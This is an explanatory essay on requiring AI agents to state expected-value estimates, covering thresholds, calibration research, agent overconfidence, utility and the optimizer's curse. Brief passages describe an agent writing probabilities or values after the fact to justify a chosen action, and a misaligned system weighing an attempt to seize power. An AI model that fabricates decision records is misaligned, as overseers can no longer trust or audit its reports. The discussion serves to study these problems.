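# Should AI agents be required to state expected-value estimates before they act?

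## What the requirement asks of an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. An agent can rarely predict an action's outcome with certainty. It can choose an action by relying on its training, or it can first write down how likely each outcome is and what each is worth, then work out which action has the highest expected value. Expected value is roughly the average result if the same choice came up many times. A developer, a company that deploys agents or a regulator could require the written estimate. Whether they should depends on how it affects the quality of decisions and what a person can learn from reading it.

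### How an agent chooses an action

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog in September 2025 that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the loop in more detail. The model receives a conversation and a list of tools. To use a tool, it writes a message addressed to that tool. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

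This loop has no built-in stage for weighing options. The model generates a command, such as one that deletes a file, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, like any other text. Training has made some commands more likely than others in a given situation. A choice based on training or experience, without a stated calculation, is called tacit judgment. Some developers prefer it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, compares the model to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgment instead of following rigid checklists.

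Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It has no fixed form. A model may go through the risks of a command one by one, or call the command "probably safe" and move on. OpenAI hides the chain of thought of some models from users and developers, though it sometimes shows them a summary.

A structured estimate has fixed fields: the options, the possible outcomes of each, a probability and a value for every outcome, and a total for every option. A reader can tell at once if a field is empty. The two formats can be combined. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) train models on a short answer that holds only a probability and an action, and also on a chain of thought that uses the probability to calculate which action to take.

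The probability in such a record is generated text. A language model computes probabilities internally, but they are for the next token. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can be nearly certain of its next word while the outcome of the task remains very uncertain, and vice versa. An agent that writes "95%" is therefore making a claim about the world, which can be wrong like any other claim.

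### The calculation

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV(action) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if the agent takes the action, v₁ is the value of that outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. The values have to share a unit, which can be minutes, dollars, or utility, a measure of how good an outcome is. Utility may not be proportional to the money or time at stake. For example, losing 2,000 minutes at once may be more than 200 times as bad as losing ten.

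Suppose an agent has written a fix for a bug in a company's software. It can apply the fix now or ask a person to check it first. A fix that works saves 60 minutes of staff time, and one that fails wastes 2,000 minutes. The check takes 10 minutes of staff time, and the person always catches a bad fix and always approves a good one. The agent estimates a 95% chance that the fix works.

Applying it now is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −43 minutes. Asking is worth 0.95 × 60 − 10 = +47 minutes, because the person stops the bad fix and the only loss is the time spent on the question. The agent should ask. The comparison changes as the stated probability rises:

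| Stated chance that the fix works | Apply now (minutes) | Ask first (minutes) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −43.0 | +47.0 | Ask, by 90 |
| 99% | +39.4 | +49.4 | Ask, by 10 |
| 99.5% | +49.7 | +49.7 | Equal |
| 99.7% | +53.8 | +49.8 | Apply, by 4 |

The decision threshold is the probability at which the best action changes. In Yamin and colleagues' general formula for choices of this kind, the threshold is the extra loss from acting when acting is wrong, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from holding back when acting is right. Applying a bad fix loses 1,990 more minutes than asking about it would, and asking about a good fix wastes 10 minutes, so the threshold is 1,990 / (1,990 + 10), or 99.5%. The 60 minutes that a good fix saves don't affect the threshold, because the company saves them whether the agent acts or asks first.

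Thresholds can lie anywhere between zero and one, and intuition about being "confident enough" is a poor guide to them. In one decision from Yamin and colleagues, a college can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is about 9%. An agent should therefore offer support at a 10% chance of dropout, whereas an agent deciding whether to apply the fix on its own should not do so even at a 99% chance of success.

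The threshold also depends on the stakes. The agent could act at any probability above 95% if a failed fix wasted only 200 minutes, but the threshold would rise to 99.95% if it wasted 20,000. If nobody has told the agent how large the loss from a failure would be, it has no threshold to apply, however good its probability estimate. Yamin and colleagues say the agent should then report the probability, state that the size of the loss is missing and make no decision. Any such requirement therefore also obliges someone to supply the values or approve the agent's guesses at them.

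The idea of letting software choose this way is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar. Two probability thresholds separate these options. If leaving the software fault alone is worth zero, the agent in the example should do nothing below about 17%, ask between 17% and 99.5%, and apply the fix above that. LookOut's users could also set both thresholds by hand, but Horvitz observed that a threshold set this way still implies a view of how bad each mistake would be. A manager who tells an agent to ask unless it is 99.5% sure is in effect treating a wrong action as 199 times as bad as a needless question.

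The result also depends on which options the agent lists. If the only person who can check the fix is asleep and waiting takes 120 minutes, then at 95% asking is worth −63 minutes and applying the fix is worth −43, so the agent does best to leave the fault alone. A three-minute automatic test that caught every bad fix would be worth 54 minutes at 95%, more than asking a person. An agent that never thought of the test would make a poor decision even though the arithmetic in its record was correct.

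*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates a threshold for when an agent searching for an answer should stop and ask a person. In its model, the agent asks immediately if asking costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

### Three forms of the requirement

Under a report-only requirement, the agent must record its estimates but need not act on them. In the example, it would write down the 95%, the three time values and the two totals, −43 and +47. It could then apply the fix anyway without breaking the rule, though a reviewer would see the mismatch.

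An agent can sometimes reasonably act against its stated estimate. An agent that states 99.7% and still asks loses four minutes on average by its own numbers. But if it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 99% to 99.8%, asking is better at the low end of that range, and a cautious agent might decide on that basis. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows for such agents and warns that strict maximisation of expected utility may be too demanding a model of how beliefs relate to actions.

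A binding requirement removes this freedom. The agent must take the action with the higher recorded expected value, so it must ask if it states a probability of 95% and apply the fix if it states 99.7%. A preference for one action can then affect the choice only through the stated probability. An agent that leans towards applying the fix, for whatever reason, can write 99.7% instead of 99.4%, and few readers could tell which figure was right.

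A binding rule also needs limits that no expected-value total can override. Suppose the user has told the agent never to change this software without permission. If that instruction entered the sum as a penalty, a large enough expected gain would outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) measures the downsides of interruptions, questions and mistaken actions in a single unit, much as the example does, but it leaves authorisation out of the calculation for this reason. The agent first determines what it is permitted to do, and the calculation ranks only those actions. OpenAI likewise requires an agent to stay within the scope agreed with the user, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest.

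In the third form, external calculation, the agent supplies estimates and a separate program uses them to compute the decision. The company would store the 60, the 2,000 and the 10 in the program. The agent would send only its 95%, and the program would return the instruction to ask. Papamarkou and colleagues argue for a similar design, in which language models make predictions and a controller outside them tracks the uncertainty, weighs the costs and picks the next step.

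This rules out arithmetic slips and stops the agent from ignoring its own totals. It doesn't fix a bad probability, but the program can correct one if it keeps a record of past estimates and results. If fixes that the agent rated at 99.7% have worked only 98% of the time, the program can use 98% instead, which changes the answer from applying the fix to asking. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend such corrections. They regard prompting and chain of thought as the current default, and grant that this approach works well where tasks are short, stakes are low and mistakes are easy to undo.

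Simpler rules that need no numbers are alternatives to all three forms. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can by default read files freely but must get a person's approval before it changes code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. With the example's figures, the default wastes almost ten minutes whenever a fix is practically certain to work, and a lasting permission loses 90 minutes on average whenever the chance is only 95%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is, what the action costs and whether it is new. A person can apply this list in seconds, but it gives no way to weigh the answers against each other when they conflict.

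### The arguments for and against

The main argument for a requirement is that it gives reviewers something to check. Suppose the agent applies the fix and a server goes down. A reviewer who has the estimate can see whether the agent overrated the chance of success or underrated the damage, instead of knowing only that the fix failed and perhaps that the agent had considered the risk low. This distinction is useful because the two errors need different corrections. If the damage figure was too low, the company can raise it from 2,000 to 20,000 without changing how the agent forecasts. Two agents that disagree about a fix can also compare estimates to find out whether they disagree about how likely the outcomes are or how much they matter.

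Records become more useful as they accumulate. Out of 1,000 fixes rated 99.7% likely to work, about three should fail, so if 50 do, the ratings are far too high. The method is weakest close to the threshold. A true rate of 99.5% would mean about five failures in 1,000, but chance alone can easily produce five when three are expected, so telling the two rates apart takes several thousand comparable cases.

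Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules and decision procedures make behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make the model harder to manipulate. They nonetheless favour judgment in most cases, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They would keep firm procedures for cases where errors would be severe, where judgment may be unreliable, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. An expected-value requirement is less rigid than most rules because its result changes with the estimates, but it can still fail when the record has no field for something important.

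The first argument against the requirement is that an agent trained on many repairs may respond to signs of trouble that it cannot turn into a probability, and it may decide worse if it has to rely on the figures it can write down. Papamarkou and colleagues favour explicit calculation but accept that good decisions do not always need it, since many reinforcement-learning methods, which train a system by rewarding good results, never represent how likely different states of the world are. Psychologists have long argued over whether experts or formulas predict better, a debate known as clinical versus actuarial prediction.

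Opponents can also object that an agent may choose first and estimate afterwards. If it has already decided to apply the fix, it can fill in 99.7% to match, and the record will look the same as one in which the estimate came first. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. That is an aim of training, and only tests of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons or numbers produced the decision, can show how far a model meets it.

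These objections concern two questions, whether a requirement makes decisions more accurate and whether it makes them easier to audit, and the answers can differ. An agent that sincerely estimates 99.7% when the true figure is 95%, and acts on that estimate, loses 90 minutes on average compared with asking. But its record is honest, so a reviewer who collects enough cases will find the error. Another agent might choose well by tacit judgment and then invent figures to fit. Its record would be worthless, and correcting the figures would not change what it did next.

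## How accurate agents' stated probabilities are

Every form of the requirement needs a probability from the agent. A developer can ask the model to state one, run the model many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probabilities it computes for its next token. These methods have different weaknesses.

### Getting a probability from a model

Any model can be asked to state a probability, and a written requirement in effect does this. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

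Repeated sampling estimates a probability by counting how often the model reaches the same conclusion, instead of asking it to state a number. If 18 of 20 runs conclude that a fix works, the estimate is 90%. This takes 20 times as much compute as a single run, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will produce a high estimate for a wrong answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. Agreement between samples was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, even with a moderate number of samples. Combining both measures from two samples worked better than using either alone with many more samples.

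Counting how often an event occurs is also impractical when the event is rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs that a model produces between once in 100,000 and once in a billion attempts. Even at the higher rate, a developer would need about 100,000 runs to see one case.

To use token probabilities, a developer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a fix will work, and reads how likely the model was to write "yes". *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found these scores better than stated confidence at detecting unsafe or invented text when false alarms had to be very rare. But many companies do not give users access to token probabilities, and training on human feedback can distort them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) also found that chain of thought makes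 models that take both images and text overconfident and changes how reliable their token probabilities are. A likely cause is that once a model has written a paragraph arguing that the fix works, "yes" is the natural next word, however weak the argument.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

A single estimate is hard to judge, because a fix rated at 95% can fail without the rating being wrong. Researchers therefore score many estimates together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

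Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of estimates, pᵢ is a stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

Suppose an agent rates 100 fixes:

| Stated chance | Number of fixes | Number that worked | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
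| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A calibration curve plots the actual success rate against the stated chance, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. This agent's curve is on the diagonal at 60% but ten points below it at 90%, where the agent is overconfident. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of fixes in each group, is five points.

The agent's Brier score is 0.205, and it would have been 0.200 if the agent had written 80% instead of 90%. An agent that gave all 100 fixes the same 70% would be perfectly calibrated, since 70 of them worked, but it would score 0.210, and its estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which fixes to check. A good forecaster also has to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure,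 with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the agent in the table gets 0.62.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Newer versions have since replaced most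 of these models, but the scores varied so widely that a company can't assume a model it hasn't tested is well calibrated.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Calibration can only be measured once the outcomes are known, but a reader can check immediately whether an agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability. If an agent gives 95% to success, 5% to a harmless failure and 3% to a server crash, the total is 103%, and the expected value depends on which figure the reader corrects. People make this mistake too. In the research reviewed by *Beyond Calibration* (2026), people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, but with three or more possibilities the total is usually higher.

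In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of every possible case in separate conversations, and the totals were typically within two percentage points of 100%. Potash's main, harder test compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other probabilities. For example, if a model gives an 80% chance that its diagnosis of a bug is right, a 95% chance that the fix works if so, and a 10% chance that it works if not, its overall estimate that the fix works should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%. The two answers differed by less than two points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when the questions were reworded.

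Answers with large contradictions were two to five times as far from the truth as consistent answers, so the contradictions were a useful warning sign. But breaking a question into parts and calculating the answer from them gave a more accurate estimate than answering directly in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Potash kept the true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the results don't show how coherent the models are near a threshold such as 99.5%.

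Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a model's probabilities contradict each other by treating them as betting odds and calculating how much a gambler could profit, whatever happened, by combining bets. In one set of answers about a stock's return, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined, when the total should have been 78.3%. A gambler could use that mistake to guarantee a profit of about one cent per dollar staked. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

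In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the answers less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. This is a reason to design the record so that an agent fills in every outcome together, although the evidence comes from one model and one type of question.

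### Forecasting real events

AI systems have recently caught up with expert human forecasters on questions about public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten professionals. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer 2026 round, which is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

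ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It argues that systems anchored to prediction markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do. The company also says that no language model has matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though it calls that a small sample.

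Even if bots do match the professionals, the ones that do are elaborate systems. The best bot in the spring tournament ran several searches for each question and combined the results of multiple runs. Combining different bots also helped. The top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two points. An agent that writes down one number before running a command doesn't have the benefit of these extra searches and combined forecasts.

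### Forecasting their own success

Agents are much less accurate at predicting whether their own work will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than random guessing at predicting which tasks they would solve.

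Barkan and colleagues then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying one dollar for a solved task and costing one dollar for a failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profit grew, mainly because it became more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Even after repeated failures, every model estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. The models' choices were roughly rational given the odds they stated, so their bad decisions came from errors in those odds.

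Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents on 100 harder software tasks. After an agent had written a solution, a second agent running the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

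Seeing the solution did not help agents tell successes from failures. Their estimates from before any work began separated the two slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a setting it could not look up. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Agents' confidence often fell as they worked, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

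Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the expected calibration error fell from 42 points to 30, but a simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced it to one point. That correction doesn't change the order in which the estimates rank the tasks, however, and this model's AUROC was only 0.58. The corrected estimates would therefore mostly be close to the average success rate of 35%, making them well calibrated but of little help in choosing which solutions to trust. For the other two models, the search for bugs lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that it found real problems, but the samples were too small to be sure.

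Newer models are also overconfident. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models read the log of their own work and predicted its score on hidden tests. Every model's predictions were too high on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. Work often scores lower on hidden tests than on the tests available during development. When the hidden cases were deliberately different, the models anticipated only 27% of that drop.

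Agents can also be too pessimistic about their own performance. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tended to overestimate how long programming tasks would take them, and extra information did not reliably improve their forecasts. An expected-value estimate that includes an agent's working time can therefore be wrong about that time as well as about the probabilities.

It isn't clear how much training can improve agents' estimates. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that uncertainty early in a long task cannot predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), by contrast, describes training agents to estimate their chance of finishing a task, using whether their practice runs succeeded as feedback. The training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal in several environments. A company whose agents do similar work every day could collect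 this feedback, but would have little for tasks that rarely come up.

### Rare and costly failures

Success in forecasting tournaments is weak evidence of how accurate an agent's estimates will be before a risky action. A tournament question names the event and is usually about something public, with news coverage and past cases to consult. Before running a command, an agent has to work out for itself what could go wrong, and the evidence may be in one company's undocumented software.

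The scores also give little weight to errors at the extremes. On average, a wrong estimate adds the square of its error to the Brier score. Stating 50% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.04, while stating 99.7% when the true chance is 95% adds only about 0.002. But in the fix-or-ask example, only the second error changes the agent's decision.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that forecasts can pass the standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extreme events. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found an example in epidemic forecasts by language models. More capable models scored better with one conventional cutoff, but worse when the score also covered unusually large outbreaks. They detected growth more accurately, but raised their worst-case figures too far in the more common situations where growth stayed moderate. An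 agent with this fault would overestimate how bad outcomes could be and ask for help too often.

A rule that lets an agent act without asking when its estimate is above a threshold also selects for overestimates. Suppose 1,000 fixes each have a 98% chance of working, and the agent's estimates range from 96% to 99.9% with an average of 98%. If the threshold is 99.5%, the agent has overestimated every fix it applies without asking, even though its estimates are right on average. Each of those fixes loses an average of 30 minutes compared with asking.

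### When an error changes the decision

An inaccurate probability does harm only if it and the true probability are on opposite sides of a decision threshold. The average harm is then the distance from the true probability to the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two losses that set the threshold. In the example, that sum is the time a failed fix wastes. The table shows the average harm for several errors, including two taken from the averages for GPT-5.2 Codex.

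| Time a failed fix wastes | Threshold for applying it | Stated chance | True chance | Agent's choice | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 minutes | 99.5% | 73% | 35% | Ask | None |
| 25 minutes | 60% | 73% | 35% | Apply | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 minutes | 99.5% | 99.7% | 95% | Apply | 90 minutes |
| 2,000 minutes | 99.5% | 100% | 22% | Apply | 1,550 minutes |

The 38-point error in the first row causes no loss, while the error of less than five points in the third row loses an hour and a half. The last row is close to what Kaddour and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates clustered near 100% although it succeeded only 22% of the time.

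Overconfidence causes most of the harm when the threshold for acting is as high as 99.5%, while underconfidence causes most of it when the threshold is low, such as the 9% threshold for offering support to a student who may drop out.

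## Putting numbers on the value of outcomes

The values of outcomes are harder to check than their probabilities, because past results can show that a probability was wrong but can't fully settle whether 2,000 minutes was the right value for a failure. A company can add up the hours its staff spent on repairs, but someone has to decide how many hours a customer's lost trust is worth before the agent can calculate an expected value.

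### Setting the prices

One way to measure a person's utilities is to offer them gambles. Suppose a manager ranks three outcomes from best to worst: the software works today, it works tomorrow, or the company loses its customers' data. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The manager then compares a guaranteed one-day delay with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If the two seem equally good when the gamble has a 99.9% chance of the best outcome, the delay has a utility of 0.999, and losing the data is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a day.

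Few people have any feeling for the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%, yet the first answer would make the loss 1,000 times as bad as the delay and the second 10,000 times. The manager may also refuse to name a figure, saying that no saving of time justifies any risk to the data. No finite number can represent that answer, so the company has to leave the harm out of the expected-value calculation and forbid the agent to risk it.

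Other values are hard to express in a common unit because people disagree about how to weigh them against each other. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, has to compare bed nets with research on climate change. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) explains that GiveWell rates options on several criteria, roughly from poor to excellent, and favours those that do well on more than one. This limits how far a single very high score can make up for low ones. A company could rate an agent's options for cost, privacy and safety in the same way, but the ratings would not produce an expected value.

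### Outcomes that nobody listed

An outcome missing from the list doesn't affect the estimate. At a 99.7% chance of success, applying the fix in the earlier example beats asking by four minutes. Suppose the fix also has a one-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the backups, which would waste another 10,000 minutes, and the person checking the fix would notice this risk. The risk adds an average of ten minutes to the time lost by applying the fix, so asking is now better by six minutes, but an agent that never thought of the backups would still apply the fix.

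Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory in the 1950s, restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, in which the decision-maker can, before making any choice, work out the implications of every piece of information that might arrive. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Savage expected people to start with snap judgments, look for contradictions among them and revise until none remained, and the formal theory describes only the result of that process.

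According to Binmore, a game is a small world almost by definition, because its rules fix what can happen. A company's servers are not a small world, so even if the agent added a line for "anything else", it would have to guess both the probability and the value of events it hasn't imagined. A more useful rule, which Binmore's account suggests, is to think the problem through again after an unforeseen event, not just adjust the old probabilities. An agent that finds an unexpected file halfway through a repair should therefore write a new list of outcomes before it continues.

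### The argument from coherence

Even with a full list and agreed prices, it isn't obvious that an agent should maximise expected utility. The best-known argument starts from four conditions on preferences:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when that chance is low enough.
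- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both options carry the same added chance of some other outcome.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent meeting all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose it has an apple, and it prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. If it pays a penny for each swap, it will end up with an apple again, three pence poorer. The argument is that a capable agent would avoid such losses and will therefore maximise expected utility.

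Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the prediction that the risk of exploitation will make advanced AI maximise expected utility. Nobody has found a guaranteed loss for agents that violate continuity. The manager who accepts no risk to the data would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk, but gets something for the money each time, even if the equal payments look odd. Removing every opening for exploitation would also require exact maximisation, which is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, and developers might do more good by improving the agent's knowledge. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though they vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences like those of the fruit trader. Bales accepts only the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation pushes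 agents towards something closer to expected-utility maximisation.

Bales also shows that the conclusion rules out no behaviour unless something limits which utilities an agent can have, because any behaviour maximises expected utility under some set of values. The fruit trader's swaps, for example, make sense if the trader values a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three. This is a serious problem for a written requirement, because an agent that chooses its values after settling on an action can produce a coherent record for anything it does. The record restricts the agent only if someone else set the values beforehand.

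The coherence argument therefore gives weak support to requiring agents to state their estimates. It concerns whether an agent's choices are consistent, which tacit judgment could also achieve, and it doesn't show that writing out the calculation helps. Coherent estimates can also be inaccurate. As Binmore points out, Savage's axioms require only that decisions be consistent with one another.

### Risk aversion

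Expected utility and expected money can favour different actions. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to a half-chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The purpose is safety. A system with goals its developers never intended might accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating if it disliked the gamble of trying to seize power. The proposal recommends this utility function:

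u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. With α at 0.01, $40 has a utility of 0.330. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316, the same as about $38 for certain, so the system takes the $40. Because utility can never rise above 1, the system would even prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources.

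Such a system still maximises expected utility, so it could meet a requirement based on this function. Under a requirement based on expected dollars, choosing the $40 would count as a $10 mistake. The rule must therefore specify which quantity the agent should maximise.

The agent's estimate also has to specify whose wealth is at stake. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AI systems cautious about their own resources, not necessarily about their users'. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money, and the proposal would pay AI systems similarly. The same curve could do damage if an agent applied it to a company's losses, because it limits how high utility can go but not how low. With α at 0.01, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000 lowers expected utility by 485, while no gain, however large, can add more than 1.

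### The optimizer's curse

Comparing many options creates a bias even when each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose an agent estimates the values of ten possible repairs that are in fact equally good, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the repair with the highest estimate. That estimate is below the true value only if all ten are, which happens once in 1,024 cases. More generally, if F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that the largest of n errors is below x is F(x)ⁿ. The average of the largest error follows from this distribution:

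| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate for the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures and proves that the average overestimate is never negative, even when the options differ. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's can't average less than zero.

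The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If all ten repairs depend on the same diagnosis, a mistaken diagnosis tends to move every estimate in the same direction.

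When the options are alike and their estimates equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but its estimated benefit is too large. The curse leads to a bad decision when the agent compares a noisy estimate with a well-known value. Suppose each of the ten repairs is really worth 40 minutes, the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and asking a person is reliably worth 47 minutes. The highest estimate among the repairs will average about 55 minutes. The agent will choose that repair over asking about 94% of the time and lose seven minutes each time.

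Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was already known about similar options, a correction called shrinkage. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected value is:

corrected value = m + k(V − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

V is the agent's estimate, m is the average true value of comparable options, s is the standard deviation of those true values, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The larger e is relative to s, the further the adjustment moves the estimate from V toward m.

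Suppose comparable repairs save 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The agent estimates that rewriting a module will save 80 minutes, with an error of 40, and that changing a setting will save 50, with an error of 10. For the rewrite, k is 400 / (400 + 1,600), or 0.2, so its corrected value is 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes. For the setting, k is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8, so its corrected value is 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 minutes. The agent should therefore change the setting, even though its original estimate for the rewrite was 30 minutes higher.

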